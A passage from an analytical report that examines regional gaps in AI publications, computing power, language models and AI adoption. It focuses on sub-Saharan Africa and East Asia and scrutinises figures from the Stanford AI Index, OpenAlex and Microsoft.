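| North America | 8.18% | 13.1% | 21,100 | 0.38 billion | 55 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4.27% | 6.8% | 11,000 | 0.51 billion | 22 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.21% | 1.9% | 3,100 | 0.66 billion | 4.7 |
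| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.83% | 1.3% | 2,100 | 1.29 billion | 1.7 |
| Unknown | 37.33% | | 96,300 | | |

The publication shares are probably slightly low for every region, because the denominator seems to be the sum of all country counts, which is larger than the number of papers.

East Asia and the Pacific has about 32 times as many AI publications as sub-Saharan Africa but also nearly twice as many people, so the gap per person is about 17 to one. The widest gap is with North America, at 33 to one. Latin America, the next lowest region, publishes nearly three times as much per person. Sub-Saharan Africa's population has since grown to about 1.35 billion, so its output has to rise by around 2.5% a year to keep the rate at 1.7.

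### One year's share, reported as twelve years'

Sakwa's *Glaring Expertise Gap* (2026) gave 0.83% as sub-Saharan Africa's share of all AI publications between 2013 and 2024, as did the news site iAfrica. This mistake is easy to make because the chart's title covers 2013 to 2024 and the chapter's text never discusses the regional shares. The text refers to the chart only in a sentence about citations, which the chart doesn't show.

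The chart plots each region's share by year and labels the right-hand end of each line with a percentage, so the percentages are the values for 2024. A matching chart for countries ends at 17.76% for China, 11.05% for Europe and 7.55% for India, and the text gives the same figures, rounded, as 2024 shares. Both news articles also treat the 26.42% for East Asia and the Pacific as a 2024 figure, although it comes from the same set of labels as the 0.83%.

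Misreading 0.83% as the region's share of all publications from 2013 to 2024, rather than of those in 2024 alone, raises the implied number of papers from about 2,100 to about 17,000. This estimate assumes that world output grew steadily from about 102,000 publications in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, for a total of roughly two million. The region's actual share for the whole period could be higher or lower than 0.83%.

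### Papers with no known country

More than a third of the publications are not assigned to any region because OpenAlex, the catalogue used for the count, lists no country for their authors. Excluding these papers raises sub-Saharan Africa's share to 1.3% and East Asia's to 42.2%. The ratio between the two regions stays at 32 to one because both shares rise by the same proportion.

That calculation assumes that the unlabelled papers come from each region in the same proportions as the labelled ones. If a fraction u of them comes from sub-Saharan Africa, then

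region's true share = 0.83% + u × 37.33%

The next table shows how the gap shrinks as u rises, with the remaining unlabelled papers divided among the other regions in proportion to their known output.

| Sub-Saharan Africa's share of the unlabelled papers | Its true share | East Asia and the Pacific's true share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3%, as among labelled papers | 1.3% | 42.2% | 32 |
| 2.6%, twice as high | 1.8% | 42.0% | 23 |
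| 5% | 2.7% | 41.6% | 15 |
| 10% | 4.6% | 40.8% | 9 |

The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but there is clearly a large gap. About 40% of the unlabelled papers, or some 38,600, would have to come from sub-Saharan Africa for its share of publications to match its share of the world's population. That is 18 times the number labelled as coming from the region.

Most of the recent increase in unlabelled papers has little to do with Africa. *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* (Jahn, 2025) examined 13.5 million articles in the journals of 25 publishers. In the September 2025 version of the catalogue, 95% of the articles from 2023 had an institution recorded, but coverage dropped sharply for later articles, to as little as 61%. The drop was especially notable at Elsevier, the largest publisher. Elsevier and Springer Nature don't pass authors' affiliations to Crossref, a registry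 from which OpenAlex takes much of its data. Jahn considers this a probable cause, along with technical problems at OpenAlex.

These publishers print papers from around the world. If East Asian researchers publish more of their work with Elsevier than African researchers do, the fall in coverage has hidden more East Asian papers, and the real gap is wider than 32 to one. Jahn also warns users of a dashboard he maintains not to rely on its affiliation data from 2024 onwards, and the ratio is for 2024.

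*Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* finds that OpenAlex is more often missing reference lists for papers from poorer countries and less prestigious institutions. These gaps don't remove papers from a country's count, but they are a sign that the catalogue's errors are not random. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) recommends filling in missing affiliations, particularly for countries and institutions that have been less visible.

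### How well OpenAlex covers African journals

The best direct evidence on Africa comes from *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck, 2024), which examined articles in all subjects published from 1996 to 2022 in journals based in Africa. OpenAlex had 1,055,096 of these articles, compared with 392,625 in Scopus and 357,879 in Web of Science, the two main commercial catalogues. This makes OpenAlex, which Stanford HAI chose, a good source for counting African work.

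Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck also compared OpenAlex with African Journals Online, a platform for journals published on the continent. OpenAlex had 98% of the platform's articles that carry a DOI, the standard identifier for a scholarly work. But 54% of the platform's articles have no DOI, and the researchers couldn't match those. If OpenAlex had none of them, it would cover only about 45% of the platform's articles. The true figure must be higher, since OpenAlex lists many African articles without a DOI.

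An article listed in OpenAlex may still not be counted. Stanford's classifier looks for AI topics in titles and abstracts, but OpenAlex has abstracts for just 62% of the African articles that neither Scopus nor Web of Science lists, and affiliations for 55%. For articles that at least one of them lists, the figures are 93% and 84%. A record without an abstract can be identified as AI research only from its title, and one without an affiliation usually ends up among the unlabelled papers.

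Affiliation text matters more than matched institutions for counting articles by country. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) explains that OpenAlex can work out a country from this text even when it doesn't recognise the institution. Of all African articles, 61% have some affiliation text, but OpenAlex links only 49% to an institution in its list. An article from a small college in Malawi that is missing from the list can still add to Malawi's count.

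Multiplying the lowest figure at each step (45% × 62% × 55%) gives a pessimistic estimate that about 15% of AI papers from obscure African journals would count towards the region. If half of sub-Saharan Africa's AI papers appear in such journals and half in international outlets, where 63% have a known region, then 39% of the region's papers would be counted, compared with 63% elsewhere. Correcting for that difference would reduce the gap with East Asia from 32 to one to about 20 to one.

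Even this correction is probably too large. Computer scientists have strong reasons to publish in international journals and conferences, and the figures for African journals include Egypt and other North African countries as well as papers by foreign authors. Poor coverage makes the region's output look smaller than it is, but it cannot explain most of the gap.

### Language and authors abroad

The count includes only English-language work, so it omits papers in French and Portuguese, the languages of university teaching in about half of sub-Saharan African countries. But it also omits China's large Chinese-language literature on AI. Including every language would raise the totals for both sub-Saharan Africa and China, and could well widen the gap between them.

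When African researchers work abroad, their publications are counted there. Nobody has measured how much this lowers sub-Saharan Africa's total. Stanford HAI's chart of how leading researchers move between regions has no panel for sub-Saharan Africa.

Whole counting favours the region because most scientific papers from much of eastern and southern Africa have a co-author in another part of the world.

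### Money and researchers

Governments, companies and universities in sub-Saharan Africa spend about half a percent of GDP or less on research, compared with a world average of nearly 2%. South Africa, the region's largest spender, is at about 0.6%, well short of African governments' 1% target. GDP per capita in the region is around $1,500, so half a percent comes to less than $8 per person a year on research across all fields. In East Asia and the Pacific, the figure is over $300.

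The gap between East Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa is roughly 40 to one in research money per person and 17 to one in AI publications, so Sub-Saharan Africa gets more AI papers for its money. The comparison overstates this advantage because much of East Asia's spending is by companies developing products, which produces few papers, and because foreign funders pay for a good deal of African research.

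The number of researchers matches the publication gap more closely. According to UNESCO, the region has a little over 100 full-time researchers per million people, compared with about 1,400 worldwide, so the world average is 11 to 14 times as high. For AI publications with a known region, the world average is about 20 per million people, or 12 times the region's 1.7. Researchers in the region therefore seem about as likely to publish on AI as researchers elsewhere, and the region has few AI papers mainly because it has few researchers of any kind.

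A shortage of researchers tends to persist because few people can train new ones. At many of the region's universities, fewer than half of the lecturers have a doctorate, and those who can supervise doctoral students often have heavy teaching loads. Master's courses are easier to expand. The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences started a one-year degree in machine intelligence in Rwanda in 2018, with money from Google and Facebook. Its graduates often have to go abroad for a doctorate, and the papers they write there count toward another region's total.

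Visas are another obstacle, though they probably affect careers more than publication counts. A conference can publish a paper whose author cannot travel, and conference papers make up only about 24% of AI publications. But researchers who miss conferences miss the contacts that lead to joint projects, jobs and funding. In 2019 Canada initially refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers who planned to attend a workshop in Vancouver at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. ICLR, another leading conference, took place in Kigali in 2023, the first time one of the field's main conferences was held in Africa.

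### Computing power and national strategies

Limited access to computing power is another constraint. In a survey by Zindi, an African platform for data science competitions, only about 5% of AI practitioners on the continent had the computing power they needed. The next table shows Stanford HAI's regional counts of state-backed AI supercomputers alongside publications and Epoch AI's wider list of models.

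| Region | AI publications, 2024 | State-backed AI supercomputers, 2025 | AI models in Epoch AI's wider list, to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia and the Pacific, with China | 68,100 | 112 | 1,179 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 34,900 | 44 | 666 |
| South Asia | 21,300 | 2 | 21 |
| United States and Canada | 21,100 | 41 | 1,743 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 11,000 | 3 | 74 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3,100 | 8 | 2 |
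| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,100 | none listed | none listed |

China has 85 of the 112 supercomputers in the first row. The chapter's summary lists South Asia, Latin America and the Middle East with the numbers 2, 3 and 8, which suggests that Latin America has three clusters and the Middle East eight. The chart shows eight for Latin America and three for the Middle East.

Sub-Saharan Africa has no line in the supercomputer chart, although South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing has run Lengau, a general-purpose public supercomputer, since 2016. Epoch AI's data cover large clusters of the specialised chips used to train advanced AI models, and Stanford HAI describes the count as a proxy for high-end capacity, not a measure of all the computing power in a country.

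Regions don't need many state computing clusters to publish AI research. South Asia has two and publishes nearly seven times as many AI papers as Latin America, which has eight. Researchers can rent computing power from commercial providers abroad, and many AI papers need little of it. But renting is hard on a small budget in a weak currency, so a lack of state clusters matters most where research money is also short.

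The largest announced project to change this is a private "AI factory" that Cassava Technologies, a company founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, announced with the chipmaker Nvidia in March 2025. Nvidia's partner is Cassava, not Zimbabwe's government, although the Index's timeline describes the project as a partnership between Zimbabwe and Nvidia. Cassava planned to install 3,000 Nvidia chips at the first site, in South Africa, and about 12,000 across five African countries within three or four years.

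If all 12,000 of Cassava's chips were H100s, a standard chip for AI work, they would make up 0.07% of the world's AI computing capacity, which the Index puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. They could still help universities a great deal, since universities rarely need thousands of chips at once, but that depends on what Cassava charges them. The Index records the announcement but no research from the project.

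National AI strategies have spread faster than computing hardware. Mauritius published one in 2018 and Rwanda in 2023, and Stanford HAI lists Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria among the countries with recent strategies. South Africa was still preparing its own, and many African countries had none. The data show whether a government has published a strategy, not whether it has funded or carried it out. Most of these strategies are also too recent to have affected papers published in 2024.

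Governments in the region have been more active in regulating data. By 2024, Sub-Saharan Africa had 71 rules that require data to stay in the country or restrict its transfer, second only to East Asia and the Pacific with 77. North America had three. But Sub-Saharan Africa has 48 countries, so it averages about 1.5 rules per country, the same as the United States and Canada. Where such a rule applies to research data, it can prevent a university from using cheaper computers abroad.

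### Masakhane and the Deep Learning Indaba

African researchers have built their own networks to make up for some of these shortages. The Deep Learning Indaba, an annual summer school and conference, began in Johannesburg in 2017. It has since met in cities including Nairobi, Accra, Dakar and Kigali, and local groups run smaller versions in many other countries. It mainly trains people and connects them with one another, and publication counts reflect this only later, if at all.

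Masakhane, a volunteer network for research on African languages, grew out of that community. In 2020 its members published tests of machine translation for more than 30 African languages, many of which had no such tests before. In 2021 they released MasakhaNER, a collection of news text in ten languages in which native speakers had marked the names of people, places and organisations. A second version in 2022 covered 20 languages. Developers need such collections to train models and to test whether they work in languages such as Hausa or Wolof.

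The country-counting rule gives little weight to papers with many authors. The first MasakhaNER paper has about 60 authors, but it counts once for Nigeria no matter how many of them work there. A network that produces a few large joint papers will look much smaller than a university where the same number of people write separately.

Masakhane has also set up an African Languages Hub. According to IT-Online, the hub and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab are working together on LINGUA Africa, a project to develop data, models and tools for African languages. The article gives no results from the project.

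### Whether few papers mean no home-grown models

Sakwa suggests that limited research could explain why the region has produced so few prominent language models. iAfrica cites unnamed analysts who make the stronger claim that the research gap undermines the region's ability to build its own. Neither article offers evidence beyond the publication share, but Epoch AI's wider list of models, which includes none from sub-Saharan Africa, seems to support them.

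But that list leaves out the region's small, language-specific models. Stanford HAI names six of them: AfriBERTa, AfriTeVa, AfroLM, AfroXLMR, EthioLLM and EthioMT. AfriBERTa's developers trained it on less than one gigabyte of text in 11 African languages, far less than commercial models use. It does well at tasks such as recognising names and sorting news articles by topic, but it is not a chatbot.

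In a rough comparison with other regions, sub-Saharan Africa does not have unusually few models for the amount of research it publishes. Latin America has two models in the list and about 3,100 publications a year, South Asia has 21 and 21,300, and the Middle East and North Africa has 74 and 11,000. At Latin America's or South Asia's ratio of models to papers, sub-Saharan Africa's 2,100 publications would correspond to one or two models. At the Middle East and North Africa's ratio, they would correspond to 14. Stanford HAI names six, which is within that range.

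Research volume is a weak guide to how many models a region builds. In the same figures, South Asia publishes nearly twice as much as the Middle East and North Africa but has less than a third as many models. The link is even weaker for notable models. Europe had 11% of AI publications in 2024 but only two of the notable models of 2025, while South Korea alone had five. Companies produced 87 of that year's 95 notable models, and universities produced one. Training such a model takes a lot of money and computing power, so a country that published many more papers but had no large AI company would still struggle to do it.

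Developers in the region can build smaller models. In 2024 Lelapa AI, a South African company, released InkubaLM, a model for five African languages with 400 million parameters. (Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and the largest models have about a trillion.) In 2025 Nigeria's government released N-ATLaS, which handles Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English. Its developers adapted a model that Meta had trained and released for download, which is much cheaper than training one from scratch.

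This kind of adaptation requires software developers and good language data more than a long record of publications. Africa had about 4.7 million developers in 2024, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate cited by IT-Online, and the number had grown by 21% a year since 2019. Few are AI specialists, but they far outnumber researchers.

It is also unclear which models count as "home-grown". Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada built AfriBERTa and AfriTeVa, and AfroXLMR came mainly from Saarland University in Germany, but several of the people involved are African. Epoch AI assigns models to countries by their authors' institutions, so adding these three to its list would raise the totals for Canada and Germany and might leave sub-Saharan Africa's at zero. The three models are better evidence that African researchers emigrate than that they lack ability or interest.

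The region can therefore build useful models for its own languages despite its low research output. But the low output means that few people are available to build them, and that many of those who could are working elsewhere.

### AI use in the region

The region is much closer to the rest of the world in using AI than in researching it. Between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, South Africa's AI adoption rate rose from 21.1% to 23.1%, according to Microsoft figures reported by the news site TechCentral. The world rate was by then 17.8%, and South Africa ranked 46th of 147 economies, two places ahead of Japan.

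Namibia and Botswana had the next highest rates in sub-Saharan Africa, at about 15%. Nigeria was at 10.1% and Kenya at 8.7%, while Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia were below 8%. Kenya's rate has been rising slowly, from 7.8% in the first half of 2025 to 8.1% in the second, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya leads AI use in East Africa, but still below global average*.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that many of the region's AI adoption rates are regional averages, not national figures. Reframed's *South Africa's AI adoption is outpacing the continent* gives Ghana and Nigeria the same 10.1% for early 2026, which suggests that both still have the shared West African figure, so ranking the two countries by it would be meaningless.

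A second figure for Kenya is more than ten times as high. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*, cites a survey by the research firm GWI in which 97.5% of Kenyan adults who are online had used at least one AI tool in the past month. This was the highest rate in the world, and the worldwide rate was 81.2%.

The survey's exclusion of offline Kenyans explains only part of the difference between its 97.5% and Microsoft's 8.7%. If about 40% of adults are online, 97.5% of them would be 39% of all adults, still more than four times Microsoft's estimate. The survey counts any AI tool, while Microsoft counts 19 services, and people who answer online surveys in Kenya are probably younger, more urban and better educated than other internet users. Many Kenyans have only a phone, and Microsoft's method is weak at counting such people. The true rate is probably well above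 8.7% and far below 97.5%.

Sub-Saharan Africa publishes a twelfth as many AI papers per person as the world average. The gap in AI use is smaller, at least in Kenya, where the rate of 8.7% is about half the world's. Using a chatbot requires a phone and an internet connection, but research also requires years of training and a salary, which the region's universities can offer to few people.

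## East Asia and the Pacific: the largest research share and fast-rising use

East Asia and the Pacific produced 26.4% of the world's AI publications in 2024, nearly twice the share of Europe and Central Asia. China produced 17.8% of the world total, or about two-thirds of the region's publications. The other countries in the region, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, together produced about 9%, more than the 7.3% from the United States.

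### Whether the region's share has really fallen

The region's share fell by about eight percentage points in a single year, from the 34.5% that the previous edition of the AI Index reported for 2023. Stanford HAI's chart labels only the 2024 values, so it gives no exact figure for the region's peak.

Taken literally, the two shares would mean that the region's output fell by 19%, from roughly 83,700 publications to 68,100, while world output grew by 6.3% in 2024, from about 242,600 to 257,890.

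Missing affiliations are a much better explanation for the drop in the region's share. Stanford HAI says the jump in papers with no known country probably reflects changes in the catalogue's metadata. Every region's share fell by about the same proportion, as expected if those changes were the cause.

| Region | Share in 2023 (2025 edition) | Share in 2024 (2026 edition) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
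| East Asia and the Pacific | 34.5% | 26.4% | −23% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 18.2% | 13.5% | −26% |
| North America | 10.3% | 8.2% | −21% |

East Asia and the Pacific had 1.9 times as many publications as Europe and Central Asia in 2023 and 2.0 times as many in 2024. A small real gain or loss might not show in these figures, because affiliations may be missing more often for some regions than for others. But there is no sign of a real decline close to eight points.

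### Volume and influence

China is ahead of the United States on three of the six measures below and behind on the other three.

| Measure | China | United States | What mostly raises a country's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | Many researchers |
| Citations of AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | Many papers, and papers that others use |
| 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024 | 41 | 46 | A few exceptionally influential papers |
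| Granted AI patents, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% | A habit of patenting at home |
| Later patents' citations of AI patents granted 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% | Older patents, and patents that others build on |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 | Companies that can afford to train large models |

A country's total citations depend on how many papers it publishes as well as how influential they are. Citation share divided by publication share is 1.2 for China, 1.7 for the United States and 1.8 for Europe, so the average American paper gets about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. China leads in total citations because it has about 2.4 times as many papers as the United States.

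Counting only the 100 most-cited papers removes most of the effect of publication volume. About one in 410 American publications from 2024 made the list, compared with one in 1,120 Chinese ones. A paper with authors in both countries counts for both, as in the publication counts.

The American lead on this list has shrunk quickly. In 2021 the United States had 64 of the top 100 papers and China had 33. China's rise from 34 to 41 in the latest year could easily be chance, because the counts in a list of 100 papers will vary by several from year to year. The American count fell by 18 over three years, which is unlikely to be chance.

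Some of that fall may reflect secrecy rather than weaker research. Companies contributed 17 of the top 100 papers in 2021 but only six in 2024, while their share of notable models kept growing. Industry produces about a quarter of American AI papers, compared with 18% of Chinese ones, so the United States loses more top papers when companies stop publishing their best work.

Hong Kong had 15 of the top 100 papers, up from no more than seven in 2023, and Australia had 14, up from two. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately from China, but adding Hong Kong's 15 to China's 41 would count some papers twice because researchers in the two places often write together.

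### Patents

East Asia's lead in patents is far larger than its lead in papers. China granted about 98,000 AI patents in 2024. South Korea's and Japan's rates per inhabitant imply roughly 7,400 and 5,300 more, which gives the three countries about 84% of the world total. The United States granted 15,920. (The chapter's text has 15,290, but the number in its chart is the one that fits the 12.1% share.)

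China's dominance in AI patents is recent. In 2015, the United States had 42.8% of granted AI patents, its highest share, and China had less than 20%. Chinese research grew a great deal in those years, but so did the incentive to patent. Local governments in China paid inventors subsidies for patents, and the national patent office began phasing out these subsidies in 2021. Patent counts also treat a minor improvement to a warehouse robot the same as a new way of training language models.

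Forward citations, the references later patents make to earlier ones, are a common measure of a patent's influence. American patents receive 51.9% of them and Chinese patents 29.8%. Comparing these figures with the 2024 patent shares exaggerates the difference, however, because the citations cover patents granted since 2010. American patents are older on average, so later inventors have had more time to cite them.

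It is fairer to compare patents of the same age. Ten years after publication, 19% of American AI patents have no citations, compared with 32% of Japanese, 42% of South Korean and 44% of Chinese patents. The American advantage therefore holds on this measure, although the Chinese patents old enough to compare date from before the boom.

Even this comparison partly reflects legal practice. American applicants have to disclose the earlier inventions they know of, so their reference lists are long, and patents everywhere mostly cite others from the same country. Stanford HAI also finds that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. This may be because American engineers are building on Chinese inventions, or because American filings cite more patents overall.

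### Notable models

National counts of notable models depend on a few companies. Alibaba released 11 in 2025 and DeepSeek released four, compared with 30 for all of China. LG AI Research released four of South Korea's five. OpenAI and Google together released 31, compared with 50 for the whole United States. A company that releases several versions of a model in a year can add more to its country's total than one that releases a single, better model.

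A country can rank first in papers and second in models because a university group can write a good paper with modest equipment, but training a leading model takes money and chips. American AI companies raised 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025.

The count doesn't show how much people use each model. For its report on the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승”*, 조 (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 75% of the text, up from about a third at the end of 2025. Alibaba and DeepSeek release models this way, so a ranking by use among these developers might favour China more than Epoch AI's list does. OpenRouter's customers are unusual, though, and most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini never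 use it.

### How many people in China use AI

In Microsoft's data, 16.4% of working-age people in China used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, slightly below the world rate of 17.8%. China's rate had risen only 0.1 percentage points since the second half of 2025, the smallest gain of all 147 economies. It was also below the 20% Microsoft's researchers estimated after DeepSeek's chatbot came out in early 2025. Either many Chinese users stopped using AI, or they moved to products Microsoft cannot track.

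Chinese figures strongly suggest that Microsoft's estimate of AI use in China is too low. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the official body that surveys internet use, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, up from 249 million six months earlier. Microsoft's rate of 15.4% for the first half of 2025 corresponds to about 150 million people.

CNNIC's count includes children and pensioners, but this explains little of the gap between its figure and Microsoft's. Even if a fifth of the users it counts were outside the 15 to 64 age range, the other 412 million would be about 42% of China's working-age population, or 2.8 times Microsoft's rate. In the United States, the survey result of 53% is only 1.9 times Microsoft's average for 2025.

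CNNIC may overcount AI users. It relies on self-reports, including from people who may have used AI only through a search engine, and it answers to a government that promotes the technology. But commercial data also suggest that use is higher than Microsoft estimates. The data firm QuestMobile estimated that in August 2025 Doubao, a chatbot from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had 157 million monthly users and DeepSeek had 143 million. Doubao alone therefore had about as many users as Microsoft's estimate implies for all AI services in China.

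The same numbers help show what Microsoft's telemetry misses. Microsoft gives DeepSeek 89% of the Chinese market, but if Doubao had more users than DeepSeek, DeepSeek's share could not be much above half. Many people use Doubao mainly as a phone app, while Microsoft observes PCs and infers phone use from web traffic. Its data probably cover the part of the Chinese market that resembles the American one, where people open a chatbot in a browser on a computer.

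Stanford HAI acknowledges a similar gap in its data on open-source software. China has 11% of the AI projects on GitHub with at least ten stars (a star is a user's mark of interest), but this figure leaves out developers who use Chinese platforms such as Gitee and GitCode.

As a rough correction, if Microsoft undercounted China only as much as it seems to undercount the United States, China's rate for early 2025 would have been about 22% instead of 15.4%. That would put China well above, rather than close to, the 14.4% average for countries with a GDP per capita of $5,000 to $15,000. Because China has almost a fifth of the world's working-age people, the correction would also raise the world rate by just over one percentage point and the Global South's by about one and a half.

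The 22% is only an illustration, since the Chinese and American surveys ask different questions. Still, Microsoft's flat figures for China are poor evidence that use there has stalled. In the McKinsey survey, AI use by organisations in Greater China rose by 13 percentage points in 2025.

### South Korea's rise

Microsoft's data are more reliable for South Korea, where American chatbots are freely available and popular. The rate of AI use there has grown faster than in any other large economy.

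| Economy | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Taiwan | 26.4% | 28.4% | 31.8% | not found |
| Vietnam | 21.2% | 23.5% | 26.5% | not found |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% | not found |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 10.7% | 12.4% | 13.4% |

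The second-quarter figures come from press coverage. Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* and 조 give 40.6% for South Korea, and InfoQuest gives Thailand's rate. Only IT之家 gives the Japanese figure.

South Korea climbed from 25th place to 12th in this period. The odds of using AI there rose by 96%, more than in the United Arab Emirates and about three times the world increase of 30%. The South Korean rate rose by 14.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 5.9 in the Global North, so nearly nine points of the increase need an explanation specific to South Korea.

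A change in Microsoft's adjustments is unlikely to account for this. If the desktop estimate had stayed at 15% and only the phone adjustment had changed, the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic would have had to rise from about 0.9 to 2.0 in a year. Independent evidence also points to heavy use. South Korea has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States, which has more than six times its population. It also scored slightly above the United States on Anthropic's index of Claude use in August 2025.

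The rise also began earlier than the table shows. Microsoft reports that the share of South Koreans using AI grew by 81% between October 2024 and the second half of 2025. That implies a rate of about 17% in October 2024, when the American rate would have been about 23%. South Korea gained about nine points before the second half of 2025 and about five more by the end of that half. The timing matters because Microsoft credits the rise to three causes that did not all happen at once.

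**Government policy** is the weakest of the three explanations. Microsoft lists government steps from July to November 2025, including a reorganised national AI committee in September and plans for more AI-focused science high schools. A committee doesn't give people a reason to use chatbots, and new schools take years to build. Microsoft also places the AI Basic Act, the country's main AI law, in this period, but parliament passed it in December 2024 and it took effect in January 2026. None of the measures from late 2025 can explain the nine points that came before them, though official enthusiasm may have encouraged employers and schools later on.

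There is stronger evidence that models' improved Korean contributed to the rise in use. Microsoft cites scores on questions from the CSAT, South Korea's university entrance exam. GPT-3.5, for a time OpenAI's best free model, scored 16 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. A model that fails a school reading test is of little use for drafting a letter, so an improvement this large would plausibly bring back people who had tried a chatbot and given up.

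The timing supports this explanation less well. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and gave free users limited access from the start. Microsoft, which calls the model the turning point, says that OpenAI released it to all users in April 2025, though its chart of Japanese scores dates the model to August 2024. The new feature in spring 2025 was image generation. A model with good Korean was therefore available before use began to rise. This is compatible with a delayed effect but doesn't explain the timing of the rise.

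GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Microsoft links it to the gain of about five points in the second half of the year. The next period's gain was larger, at 6.4 points, even though the model already had a perfect score on the exam. Korean ability may have continued to improve in ways the exam can't measure. It is at least as likely that people were learning from friends and colleagues who already used AI.

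In April 2025, South Koreans shared large numbers of ChatGPT images in the style of Studio Ghibli. The timing suggests that this craze may explain part of the early rise in South Korea's AI use. It could also have raised the average for the second half of 2025, because all of those months came after it, compared with only some in the first half. Microsoft says that "engagement data" suggest many newcomers kept using AI, but it gives no figures and cites only news reports about the initial spike. The craze also spread to many other countries, where AI use grew much less.

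Microsoft leaves out at least one other possible cause of the increase. Kakao, which runs South Korea's dominant messaging app, KakaoTalk, added ChatGPT to the app in October 2025, and the largest gain came soon afterwards. Microsoft's method would not directly record chats inside a phone app, but people who first used ChatGPT there might have gone on to use it at work.

Hwang, a reporter for the South Korean site DigitalToday, lists further factors that Microsoft cites for Asia as a whole, including long-term investment in digital infrastructure and consumers' openness to new technology. These help explain why South Korea could adopt AI quickly, but they can't explain the timing, because the country had fast internet and keen consumers well before 2025.

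Taiwan is about as rich as South Korea, also has a large electronics industry, and had a slightly higher adoption rate in early 2025. By the first quarter of 2026, it was more than five percentage points behind. Chatbots were probably better at Chinese than at Korean at first, so the difference is consistent with the language explanation, but KakaoTalk or a stronger local craze could explain it equally well.

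### Japan and the quality of Japanese-language models

Microsoft's most detailed argument about language concerns Japan. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50% in Japanese and 70% in English. GPT-4o scored 80% and 89%, which cut the gap from 20 points to nine. On a harder version of the test, MMLU-Pro, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English.

The broad improvement is clear, but GPT-5's two-point lead in Japanese probably means little. Microsoft compiled the scores from several leaderboards, and small differences in question wording can shift a result by that much. Microsoft also reports a rise from 50.8% to over 90% on Japanese professional exams, but those figures come from studies of different exams, for doctors and for radiological technologists, so they don't show progress on a single test.

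Japan's adoption rate rose from 16.7% in the first half of 2025 to 22.5% in early 2026, which moved it from 56th place to 48th. The rate reached 24.7% in the second quarter, a relative increase of about 10% that IT之家 describes as the largest in the world. Microsoft's figures show that Japan's rate rose by 3.4 points in the first quarter and the world's by 1.5. Japan's gain was therefore 2.3 times as large in points and about twice as large in percentage terms, not more than three times as fast, as Microsoft says.

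Microsoft also points to code uploads on GitHub, which grew by 129% in a year in Japan and by 78% worldwide. This is weak evidence about language, because programmers write code in much the same way everywhere and AI coding tools improved for all of them at the same time. Uploads also measure how much code people and their AI tools produce, not how many people use AI.

If better language skills in AI models raise use, then use should have risen most in countries where those skills improved most, and less in English-speaking countries, where chatbots worked well from the start. Consistent with this, the odds of using AI rose by 69% in South Korea and 45% in Japan between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but by only 28% to 31% in the United Kingdom, the United States and Ireland. Indonesia fits less well, with a rise of 24%, although Indonesian is one of the languages in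 Microsoft's multilingual benchmark.

Language alone cannot explain AI use in Japan and South Korea either. Models became good at both languages at about the same time, yet South Korea's lead over Japan grew from nine percentage points to 16. If GPT-5 is as capable in Japanese as in English, models' poor Japanese no longer explains why Japan's rate in early 2026 was only about half the United Kingdom's 42.2%. Microsoft also attributes the growth to national policy and a wider choice of AI products, and Japan passed a law to promote AI in May 2025.

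Most people probably won't use a chatbot regularly until it is good at their language and they have a reason to start. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) describes Asia's growth as "driven in part" by better models.

### Income and the speed of change

Income growth explains little of either country's rise in adoption. South Korea's and Japan's economies each grew by about 1% in 2025. In the Microsoft researchers' data, the richest group of economies is about four and a half doublings of income above the poorest, and its adoption is about 26 points higher, so each doubling goes with roughly six more points. At that rate, 1% growth would add less than 0.1 points.

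South Korea would have had to become nearly six times as rich to gain 14.7 points through income alone. Japan would have needed an income about 2.6 times as high to gain its eight points that way.

Income alone does not determine how many people use AI. Japan, Spain and South Korea all have a GDP per capita of about $32,000 to $36,000, but in the first quarter of 2026 their adoption rates were 22.5% in Japan, 44.2% in Spain and 37.1% in South Korea. A country's adoption rate can also rise through much of that range in little more than a year.

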